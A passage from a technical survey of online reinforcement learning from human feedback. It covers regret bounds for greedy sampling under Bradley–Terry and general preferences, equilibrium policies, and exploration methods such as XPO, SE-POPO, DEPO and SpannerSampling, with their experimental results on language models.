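One player chooses $\pi$ to make this large and the other chooses $\pi'$ to make it small, so each pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy $\pi^*$. A policy that plays itself wins half the time and the two penalties cancel, so the value at equilibrium is 1/2. The equilibrium policy has the Gibbs form, with the chance of beating $\pi^*$ itself in place of the reward:

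$$\pi^*(a|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)\, e^{\eta P^*(x,a,\pi^*)}.$$

Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, it has no closed formula. Wu and colleagues compute it by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which converged in their experiments.

In the earlier cycle of thorough, brief and funny answers, where the preferred answer always wins, suppose the reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\eta = 2$, the equilibrium policy gives them about 64%, 19% and 16%. The funny answer gains most in relative terms because it beats the most common answer. Without a penalty, each answer would get one third.

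Regret compares the learner's policy $\pi_t$ with the opponent that does best against it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi_t,\pi')\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues show that each term equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\tilde\pi_t)/\eta$, where $\tilde\pi_t$ is the best response to $\pi_t$. This matches the formula for rewards, except that the second policy in the divergence now depends on the learner's policy. In the example, the best response to the reference policy has probabilities of 70%, 17% and 13%, so a learner that always plays the reference policy has regret of 0.024 per round.

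### Greedy sampling with comparisons

In October 2025 Wu and colleagues proposed an algorithm that has no exploration bonus and needs no confidence intervals. It starts from the reference policy, and each round goes as follows:

1. The learner receives a prompt $x_t$ and draws one response $a_t$ from its current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $b_t$, from the reference policy.
2. A rater says which response is better.
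3. The learner refits its model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. Under Bradley–Terry, this is a reward model. Otherwise it is a model of win probabilities.
4. The next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the exact optimum for the fitted model, which is either the Gibbs policy for the estimated rewards or the equilibrium policy for the estimated win probabilities.

Wu and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences, where earlier work implied only a $\sqrt{T}$ bound. Their bounds are proportional to $d\log(NT/\delta)$, where $d$ is an eluder dimension defined on pairs of responses. The theorems state an additional factor of $e^\eta$, but the proofs give larger factors, $\eta e^{2\eta}$ for Bradley–Terry and $\eta e^{3\eta} + \eta^3 e^{9\eta}$ for general preferences. The second factor is about 8,100 at $\eta = 1$.

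In September 2026 Wang and colleagues analysed the same algorithm again and removed the eluder dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, under realizability and with random prompts, regret is at most of order

$$\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta) \quad\text{(Bradley–Terry)}, \qquad \eta e^{3\eta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta) \quad\text{(general preferences)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry proof follows the one for greedy sampling with scores, where the loss is quadratic in the estimation error. The relevant error is now in the estimated reward difference between two responses. Maximum likelihood keeps the sum of this error's expected squares over past rounds below $24e^2\ln(2NT^3/\delta)$. With scores, the constant is 72 instead of $24e^2 \approx 177$, so the bound for comparisons is about two and a half times as large.

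General preferences need a different argument, because an error in the model changes both the learner's policy and the opponent that would exploit it. Here $G_t$ denotes the regret of round $t$, and $\varepsilon_t^2$ denotes the expected squared error in the predicted win probability when a response from $\pi_t$ is compared with one from the reference policy.

1. $G_t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$ times a measure of the distance between $\pi_t$ and its best response $\tilde\pi_t$. If the two policies are nearly the same, even a large error in the model has little effect.
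2. Since $G_t$ equals the KL divergence between these policies divided by $\eta$, low regret in turn forces them to be close. The distance is at most $\sqrt{2\eta e^{\eta} G_t}$.
3. Together these give $G_t \le \varepsilon_t\sqrt{2\eta e^{\eta}G_t}$, and therefore $G_t \le 2\eta e^{\eta}\varepsilon_t^2$.

The regret is again quadratic in the error. The argument also reduces the factor in the eluder-dimension bound from $\eta e^{3\eta} + \eta^3e^{9\eta}$ to $\eta e^{\eta}$. At $\eta = 1$, the factor falls from about 8,100 to about 2.7.

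### Where the exponential comes from

The data come from past policies, but the regret depends on the model's error under other policies. As with scores, the KL penalty connects the two, because any two policies that could be optimal assign each response probabilities within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of each other. Wu and colleagues show that this bound also holds for the equilibrium policies of general preference models. Past data therefore cover the responses of every candidate policy up to this factor.

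This coverage replaces the eluder dimension, but it becomes exponentially worse as the penalty weakens. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent response with reward 1 once in 10,000 draws, and all other responses have reward 0. The table shows how often the optimal policy would use the excellent response, and how much a learner loses if it does not know about it and keeps following the reference policy:

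| $\eta$ | Share of the excellent response in the optimal policy | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 |

Under a strong penalty, not knowing about rare responses adds little regret because the optimal policy hardly uses them either. At $\eta = 10$ the penalty is weaker, and missing a rare but excellent response adds much more. If the fitted model gives every response the same reward until the data show a difference, greedy sampling draws twice per round from the reference policy, and the excellent response first appears after about 5,000 rounds on average. By then the learner's regret is almost 600.

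Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary. This example suggests that some exponential growth is unavoidable for greedy sampling. If the excellent response has reference probability $e^{-\eta}$, the learner waits about $e^{\eta}/2$ rounds to see it and loses about $0.7/\eta$ per round. The wait grows like $e^{\eta}$, much more slowly than the $e^{2\eta}$ and $e^{3\eta}$ in the bounds, so the bounds may still be loose.

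The next table gives the exponential factors, and the number of rounds after which the full bounds, with their constants, fall below the largest regret that always following the reference policy can cause. For $\eta = 1$, 5 and 10, that regret is 0.12, 0.48 and 0.67 per round under Bradley–Terry, and 0.04, 0.18 and 0.27 for general preferences. The table assumes a million models and $\delta = 0.01$:

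| $\eta$ | $e^{2\eta}$ | Rounds, Bradley–Terry | $e^{3\eta}$ | Rounds, general preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 13 million | 20 | 6.4 million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 100 billion | 3.3 million | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 490 million | $6 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ |

At $\eta = 1$, the general model needs fewer rounds, even though its assumptions are weaker. Its regret is measured in win probabilities, so the proof does not need to convert errors in win probabilities into errors in rewards.

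The theorems also do not show that learning online helps. Wu and colleagues prove that a fixed dataset of comparisons yields an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy under Bradley–Terry once its size is of order

$$\frac{\eta e^{2\eta}\, C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, $C$ is 1. Converting the online regret bound into a sample requirement gives the same exponential factor and an extra logarithm. In practice, sampling from the current policy could still be better. As the policies settle near the optimum, they become much more similar than the factor $e^{2\eta}$ allows for, but the bound uses that worst-case factor in every round.

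### Choosing the opponent for its uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also analyse versions that explore deliberately, BT-UCB for Bradley–Terry and GP-UCB for general preferences. Both draw $a_t$ from the same greedy policy as before, but they choose $b_t$ as the response whose comparison with $a_t$ is most uncertain given the data, rather than drawing it from the reference policy. In the example with the rare excellent response, BT-UCB would try that response at the first opportunity, since the models differ only on that response.

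The algorithms leave the fitted model unchanged. If they added a bonus to its predicted win probabilities, as ordinary UCB does to rewards, the probabilities of $a$ beating $b$ and of $b$ beating $a$ could add up to more than 1.

Up to logarithms, both algorithms have regret of at most order

$$\min\big(\eta d,\ \sqrt{dT}\big),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension for the relevant preference model. The exponential disappears because the most uncertain opponent is at least as informative as any the proof might need, so no conversion between policies is necessary. For a very weak penalty, the bound returns to the usual $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

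Under Bradley–Terry, greedy sampling has the smaller bound under the same condition as with scores, when $e^{2\eta}\ln T$ is below the eluder dimension. For general preferences, $e^{3\eta}\ln T$ has to be below it. At 100,000 rounds and ignoring constants, this gives the following limits on $\eta$:

| Eluder dimension | Greedy bound is smaller under Bradley–Terry | Under general preferences |
|---|---|---|
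| 200 | for $\eta$ below 1.4 | for $\eta$ below 1.0 |
| 10,000 | for $\eta$ below 3.4 | for $\eta$ below 2.3 |

Greedy sampling has a clearer advantage in computation. In every round, the UCB versions have to search all possible responses and, for each one, find the two models whose predictions differ most, which is impossible to do exactly with a language model.

### Simulations

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on small synthetic problems. Each prompt was a random vector with five coordinates between 0 and 1, and the learner chose among six fixed actions, which were also random vectors. A random $5\times5$ matrix determined the rewards in the Bradley–Terry problem, and a random $5\times5\times5$ array determined the win probabilities in the general one. They set $\eta$ to 1 and repeated each experiment five times.

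Under Bradley–Terry, the optimistic learner added an uncertainty bonus with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. For general preferences, choosing the most uncertain opponent required too much computation even at this size, so the learner drew one or three candidates from its current policy and used the winner of a small tournament among them as the opponent.

The regret curves of all methods had a similar shape, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger constants in greedy sampling's bound. In further runs with $\eta$ at 1, 2 and 3, greedy sampling converged each time.

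These experiments are a mild test. At $\eta = 1$, every policy in the general preference problem gives each of the six actions at least 37% of its reference probability, so even a greedy learner will almost certainly explore. The tournament is also a weak form of optimism, since it favours responses that seem good over responses that are uncertain. In the Bradley–Terry problem, rewards built as described would average about 3, outside the range the theorem assumes, unless the code rescales them.

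### Which response counts

Both regret definitions evaluate only the learner's policy $\pi_t$ and ignore the response from the reference policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defends this convention on the grounds that only the policy to be deployed ultimately matters. That is reasonable when a company pays raters to compare responses before release, but less convincing when the comparisons come from users who wanted a good answer.

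If the reference response counted too, regret would grow linearly whenever the reference policy is suboptimal. The reference policy never improves, so it loses the same amount on average in every round, however much the learner's own policy improves. In the earlier example with two answers worth 0.6 and 0.4, a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 2$, that loss is 0.0099 per round, or about 990 over 100,000 rounds. In the cycle of thorough, brief and funny answers, the total is about 2,400.

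BT-UCB has the same problem more severely. It picks its opponent deterministically, and the KL penalty is high for any policy that always gives the same response. By the exact formula for regret, always choosing $b$ has regret $\ln(1/\pi^*(b|x))/\eta$ per round. In the two-answer example, this is at least 0.26 per round, even if BT-UCB always picks the better answer as the opponent.

Under Bradley–Terry, a simple change avoids linear regret. The learner can draw both responses independently from its current policy. The loss depends on the variance of the reward error across responses, so the proof can measure that error relative to any opponent, including one from an earlier version of the learner's policy. Only one of the two responses then has to be converted from one policy to another. The table shows the exponential factor that this argument gives for the learned policy under each way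 of collecting data:

| Source of the two responses | Factor in the bound | Regret if both responses count |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | $e^{\eta}$ | linear |
| One from each policy | $e^{2\eta}$ | linear |
| Both from the current policy | $e^{2\eta}$ | logarithmic |

An algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore have logarithmic regret even when the regret counts every response the rater reads. Collecting all data from the reference policy gives the smallest factor because each candidate policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's by a ratio of at most $e^{\eta}$, while those of two candidates can differ by a ratio of up to $e^{2\eta}$.

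### Why the reward scale matters

The curvature constant $\kappa$ does not appear in the Bradley–Terry bounds because the proofs absorb it into the constant factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is only about 5.1.

That range is a strong assumption about raters. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a win probability of 73%, so the model rules out any pair of responses on which more than 73% of raters agree. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the reward difference is 2.9, and if 99% do, it is 4.6.

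Rescaling the rewards cannot restore the small constant. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 5 and a developer divides them all by 5. The raters' choices stay the same, so a difference of 0.2 on the new scale must still give a win probability of 73%, and a difference of 1 must give 99.3%. The curve relating reward differences to win probabilities becomes five times as steep in the middle and remains nearly flat at the ends. The unit of reward therefore determines how noisy comparisons are, whereas with scores it is a matter of convention.

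The penalty doesn't escape the change of scale either. To keep the same optimal policy after dividing rewards by 5, the developer has to multiply $\eta$ by 5. For rewards from 0 to $B$ in the original units, the proof of Wang and colleagues would give a factor of

$$e^{2\eta B}\kappa^2, \qquad \kappa = 2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}.$$

At $\eta = 1$, this is about 190 for $B = 1$ and about 500 million for $B = 5$.

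The general preference model avoids $\kappa$ because it allows every win probability from 0 to 1 and measures regret in win probability. Its $\eta$ also has a different meaning, since it sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy in units of win probability instead of reward.

### Bilinear preferences and other penalties

The results so far depend on the Gibbs form of the optimal policy, which is specific to the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues ask whether fast rates need that form. They study a model in which each response has $d$ known features $\phi$, and

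$$P^*(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\phi(x,a)^\top\, \Theta\, \phi(x,b)\big).$$

The unknown matrix $\Theta$ is skew-symmetric, so exchanging $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign of the score. The two win probabilities therefore add up to 1, but preferences can still form cycles. With two features, one number $s$ determines $\Theta$, and the score for two unit feature vectors is $s$ times the sine of the angle between them. For $s = 2$ and three responses spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next one 85% of the time.

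Their penalty can be any strongly convex function of the policy (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), such as the KL divergence or negative entropy. The proof has the same structure as the argument for general preferences above. Regret is at most the model error times the distance between the policy and its best response, and strong convexity bounds that distance by the square root of the regret. Regret is therefore at most quadratic in the model error because of the penalty's curvature, even if the penalty is not the KL divergence.

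Without the Gibbs form, the penalty no longer guarantees coverage, so Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under this policy is at least $C_{\min}$. Since features have length at most 1, $C_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/d$. They suggest that sampling from several language models, or at several temperatures (settings for how random the output is), could provide this variety.

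Their version of greedy sampling takes one response from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate and the other from the exploration policy. For the KL penalty, and with $\kappa$ again the inverse of the smallest slope, its regret is at most of order

$$\min\Big(\frac{\eta\,\kappa\, d^4}{C_{\min}}\log^2 T,\;\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa T}{C_{\min}}}\,\log T\Big).$$

The bound is linear in $\eta$ and becomes a $\sqrt{T}$ bound when the penalty is weak, but it depends heavily on the number of features. For ten features and the best possible $C_{\min}$ of 0.1, the factor $\kappa d^4/C_{\min}$ is at least 400,000, because $\kappa$ is never below 4. For the same model, the bound of Wang and colleagues instead has a factor of about $e^{3\eta}d^2$, which exceeds 400,000 once $\eta$ is above about 2.8.

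The dependence on $d$ can be weaker if $\Theta$ has low rank, so that only a few combinations of features affect preferences. For this case Lee and colleagues analyse an explore-then-commit method. The learner draws both responses from the exploration policy for $T_0$ rounds, fits a low-rank matrix, and uses the resulting equilibrium policy for the rest of the run. After $T_0$ rounds the squared error is of order $1/T_0$, so the quadratic loss adds about $\eta T/T_0$ over the remaining rounds. Balancing this against the $T_0$ rounds of exploration gives $T_0 \approx \sqrt{\eta T}$. If the loss were linear in the error, the same calculation would give the familiar $T^{2/3}$. For a matrix of rank $2r$, the full bound is of order

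$$\frac{\kappa}{C_{\min}^2}\sqrt{\eta\, r\, T\log(d/\delta)}.$$

The number of features $d$ appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but $1/C_{\min}^2$ is at least $d^2$, so the bound depends on $d$ mostly through the coverage term. With ten features, $r = 1$, $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is smaller than the $\log^2 T$ bound for greedy sampling until about 30 billion rounds, ignoring constants. The theorem's condition on $T$ requires at least 11 million rounds in this example, again ignoring constants.

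## Exploration methods for language models: guarantees and experiments

The optimistic algorithms for learning from comparisons have to search all possible responses in every round, which is infeasible with a language model, so researchers have built approximations. Most add an exploration term to the training loss, and some change which responses the raters compare. In experiments, these methods usually beat training without deliberate exploration, but much of the improvement comes from collecting new comparisons of the current model's responses.

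### Iterative training under a KL penalty

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a contextual bandit analysis of the KL-regularised objective that developers were already using to train language models. Its algorithm collects comparisons in batches. For each prompt, the main policy, which is the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate, gives one response, and a second policy, the enhancer, gives the response to compare it with. If earlier data cover the best responses well, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise the algorithm picks an enhancer whose responses differ from the main policy's in directions of feature space with little data, and lets it move away from the main policy only as far as the extra information justifies.

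For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, this second version finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from about $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\kappa$ is the curvature constant. With ten features, it needs only about 36 batches, which matters because each batch requires another training run. Developers already worked in similar rounds. For Llama 2, for example, Meta combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with about 1.4 million collected during training.

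The uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks, so the experiments used variants of the main policy as the enhancer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where a stronger language model judges the answers. This result supports iterative training but doesn't test the uncertainty-driven exploration in the theorem.

### A bonus in the DPO loss

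Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the Gibbs formula, so that the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, divided by $\eta$, serves as the estimated reward up to a constant for each prompt. If $a_i^+$ is the winning response and $a_i^-$ the losing one, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma\Big( \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(a_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+|x_i)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(a_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^-|x_i)} \Big).$$

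Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference label, refits the policy and repeats. This exploration is passive, relying entirely on the policy's own randomness. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it can fail with only two possible responses. For any $\eta$ above about 12, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\frac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At $\eta = 100$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy almost never gives the better response, so the learner doesn't discover it.

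Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and the other, $b_i$, from the reference policy. It then minimises

$$L(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(b_i|x_i), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gave. To see why this is a form of optimism, write the Gibbs formula as

$$V(x) = r(x,b) - \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(b|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)},$$

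where $V(x)$ is the highest penalised value available for the prompt. Suppose $\eta = 2$ and response $b$ has an estimated reward of 0.4. A policy that leaves the probability of $b$ unchanged corresponds to $V = 0.4$. A policy that halves it corresponds to $V = 0.75$, which requires better responses elsewhere. The bonus favours the second policy until comparisons contradict it. Feel-good Thompson sampling uses the same idea when it favours models that predict a high best reward.

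After $T$ comparisons, XPO's best policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log N}{T}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the width of the reward range and $N$ the number of policies. The coverability $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy in the class. With two responses it is at most 2, because uniform sampling covers both, even if the reference policy almost never gives one of them. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on $\eta$, but an exponential in the reward range remains. The number of comparisons grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5.

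Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, in three iterations of about 20,000 prompts each. A preference model supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, the starting model scored 9.1, iterative DPO 27.3 and XPO 29.4. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 9.4, 24.9 and 27.2. XPO led DPO by about two points on each, but Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by three or four points. On a benchmark of school mathematics, DPO ended slightly below the starting model and XPO 2.5 points above it.

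### Comparing against a stronger opponent

Xie and colleagues considered the exponential in the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of opponent instead. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is worth 10 and the current policy's answer is worth 8. The table shows how visible the missing 2 is when raters compare each answer with the same opponent. The last column gives the number of comparisons after which the difference equals one standard error of the current answer's win rate:

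| Opponent's reward | Current answer wins | Best answer wins | Difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 99.995% | 0.03 points | 4,000 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points | 73 |
| 7 | 73% | 95% | 22 points | 4 |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 2 |

A learner that always compares its answers with those of a poor reference policy soon wins nearly every comparison, so further comparisons teach it little. This worst case produces both the exponential factor in earlier bounds and the factor $\kappa$.

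The fourth column is the preference regret of one round. In general, if $b_t$ comes from an opponent policy and $a_t^*$ from the best policy, preference regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[ P^*(a_t^* \text{ beats } b_t) - P^*(a_t \text{ beats } b_t) \big].$$

Preference regret measures the shortfall in win rate against the opponent. It can be low against a weak opponent even when the loss of reward is large. But Chen and colleagues prove that if the reward of $a_t$ exceeds that of $b_t$ by at most 1, then the shortfall in reward of $a_t$ is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability.

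The learner has no strong opponent at the start, so their algorithm, SE-POPO, builds one in stages:

1. The reference policy serves as the first opponent.
2. The learner trains against the current opponent for a fixed number of rounds. It minimises the DPO loss minus a bonus proportional to its own predicted win rate against that opponent.
3. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent, and the learner starts again.

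Even a weak opponent is useful for one stage. If the best answer beats it almost every time, a policy with low preference regret must also beat it most of the time. A policy that wins 80% of comparisons against an opponent has a reward about 1.4 higher, so the opponents improve by a constant amount per stage. About $R_{\max}$ stages are enough, and the total number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

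up to logarithms, where $N$ is the number of reward models. For a reward range of 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, whereas the corresponding factor in the XPO bound is about 12 billion. The new bound is still large. With $d = 10$, a million reward models and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about a billion comparisons before constants.

The theorem also assumes that win probabilities, not rewards, are linear in $d$ features. If rewards are linear instead, the regret bound can again grow exponentially with the reward range through its dependence on $d$, because the usual complexity bounds for logistic models grow that way. Because $\eta$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the result concerns plain reward and does not benefit from the logarithmic rates of a fixed KL penalty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes another way of sampling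 responses and proves a regret bound that is polynomial in all model parameters.

Computing the full bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their implementation keeps only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, so in practice it resembles XPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations and used one reward model both to label the training comparisons and to judge held-out prompts of the same kind:

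| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one iteration | 62.4 | −4.50 | – | 1,645 |
| DPO, three iterations | 72.4 | −2.33 | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO, three iterations | 73.0 | −2.09 | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO, three iterations | 73.3 | −2.03 | 40.1 | 2,358 |

The starting model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2. Of nine academic tasks, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. The slightly longer responses may be a side effect, since a policy can lower the probability of given responses by writing longer ones.

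The choice of opponent made a bigger difference than the bonus. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO on AlpacaEval prompts, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from the reference policy. Between the second and third iterations, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 in the first setup, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. (Their table swaps the two final values, but their main results and discussion fit this reading.) The win rates after three iterations were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively.

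This supports the explanation that the comparisons were uninformative. It also counts against one detail of XPO, which avoids drawing both responses from the current policy because the learner may then fail to explore when the penalty is weak. Both concerns are valid in theory, but in this experiment easy wins over the reference policy seem to have been the more serious problem.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

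The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO don't record which kinds of response the raters have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add such a record. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of the starting model's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers. If $\psi$ is the difference between the vectors of two responses, the uncertainty of the pair is proportional to

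$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi},$$

where the matrix $V_t$ summarises past comparisons as in LinUCB. DEPO adds this amount to the estimated reward difference before the logistic function turns it into a predicted win probability, and uses the result as the bonus.

In the worst case, its preference regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log N + e^{O(S)}d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, where $S$ bounds the length of the reward weights. This bound again contains the exponential factor that SE-POPO was designed to remove. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for data that vary in every direction of feature space, but it is no better. It replaces $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a smaller term, where $\gamma$ is the least average variation in any direction. Since $\psi$ has length at most 1, $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$, so $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt{T}$.

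The DEPO experiments used the same three-iteration setup as Chen and colleagues. On held-out prompts, DEPO reached a win rate of 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for Chen and colleagues' method and 72.5% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO scored 41.6, their method 40.1 and DPO 36.1. DEPO also collected somewhat more varied comparisons.

DEPO's lead was larger in code generation, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. On medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 3.8% before training. DPO raised this to 14.5%, XPO and the method of Chen and colleagues to about 15%, and DEPO to 18.8%. On hard problems, DEPO led DPO by only one percentage point, 9.7% to 8.7%.

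It is unclear how much of this comes from the uncertainty term. The starting model's activations are fixed, so a pair's uncertainty doesn't depend on the policy and affects training only by changing the pair's weight. At the chosen setting, a typical uncertainty bonus is 0.02, which changes a pair's weight in the bonus gradient by at most about 2%. As printed, the practical loss also raises the probability of the opponent's responses, whereas Chen and colleagues' loss lowers it, so the two methods differ in more than the uncertainty term.

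One ablation result is also hard to explain. With a tenth of the usual exploration weight, average reward on held-out prompts fell to −3.89, below the −2.36 of DPO with no bonus. A weaker bonus should bring the results closer to those of DPO.

### What the reference policy makes possible

A method can need few ratings and still require far too much computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count two things separately: the responses that someone has to rate, and the responses that the model has to generate. They study policies of the Gibbs form with linear rewards, and measure coverage by

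$$C = \max_{x,a} \frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}.$$

Good coverage means a small $C$. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives the excellent response once in 10,000 draws, $C$ is about 6,900 at $\eta = 10$.

Passive methods such as online DPO can need about $C$ ratings, because they have to wait for an excellent response to appear. Active exploration removes $C$ from the number of ratings, but Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove it from the computation. For rewards with a range of 1 and enough features, an algorithm must either rate a constant fraction of all possible responses or generate at least about $\min(C, e^{\eta/2})$ of them. In the proof, one response is much better than the rest, and the reference policy rarely gives it. The learner can draw from the reference policy until that response appears or try reward weights at random, which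 takes even longer in many dimensions.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit by generating many responses and asking for few ratings:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs from the reference policy. It asks for ratings only if the two responses differ in a direction of feature space that the rated pairs do not yet cover. The number of such pairs is limited by the number of features, however many responses the model generates.
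2. It then fits a reward model and draws responses from the corresponding Gibbs policy, but treats the predicted reward difference as zero wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty. To sample from this policy, it generates responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that increases with its predicted reward.

For small $\varepsilon$, the number of ratings is of order $\eta d^2R_{\max}^2/\varepsilon$, which is the fast rate that a KL penalty allows. The number of generated responses is of order $C\eta^2R_{\max}^2$ times the square of the number of ratings. With ten features, a reward range of 1, $\eta = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 6{,}900$, these formulas give about 100,000 ratings and $7 \times 10^{15}$ generated responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both numbers are polynomial, so the algorithm counts as efficient, but the guarantee is far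 from practical.

Coverage may also be much worse than in this example. Xiong and colleagues note that a policy's KL divergence from the starting model can exceed 25 during training. Since the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's, the largest ratio must be at least $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. If the optimal policy is that far from the starting model, searching by repeated sampling is infeasible.

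The third result of Foster and colleagues is a limit on methods that explore by modifying the training loss, such as XPO, which always draws responses from a policy in the class it is training. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method of this kind can guarantee both few ratings and polynomial running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow exponentially with $\eta$. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its filtered responses don't come from such a policy. The theorem is about the hardest cases, so a modified loss may still work well on typical ones, but something outside XPO's guarantee would have to explain why.

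Exploring one token at a time can reduce the computation. If the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of each next token, coverage per token is at most 2, while $C$ can be as large as $2^{100}$ over 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the coverage per token. The algorithm requires that a policy of the same linear form can represent the optimal choice at every token. Linear rewards for whole responses do not ensure this.

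### Fresh data or deliberate exploration?

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, DPO without any bonus gained ten points on held-out prompts between the first and third iterations. After three iterations SE-POPO was one point ahead, and in the later experiments DEPO was 1.6 points ahead. Iteration therefore helped far more than the bonuses did. But each iteration added comparisons that were also fresher, so these experiments can't separate the effect of freshness from the effect of more data.

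Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four methods at equal numbers of comparisons. They trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. A larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback, played the rater:

| Method | Responses that the rater compares | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | After all comparisons |
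| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Two at random out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The two out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | Every 64 comparisons |

The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 predictors, each made of two small networks, to the reward model. It picks the pair of responses for which the predictors' win probabilities vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

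With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline training on 200,000. The tenfold saving combines the effects of using fresh data and choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings a large gain. Comparing the last two methods is a fair test of the effect of choosing pairs, because both update the policy in nearly the same way. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this is much weaker evidence than the measured tenfold saving because it requires extending the offline curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion.

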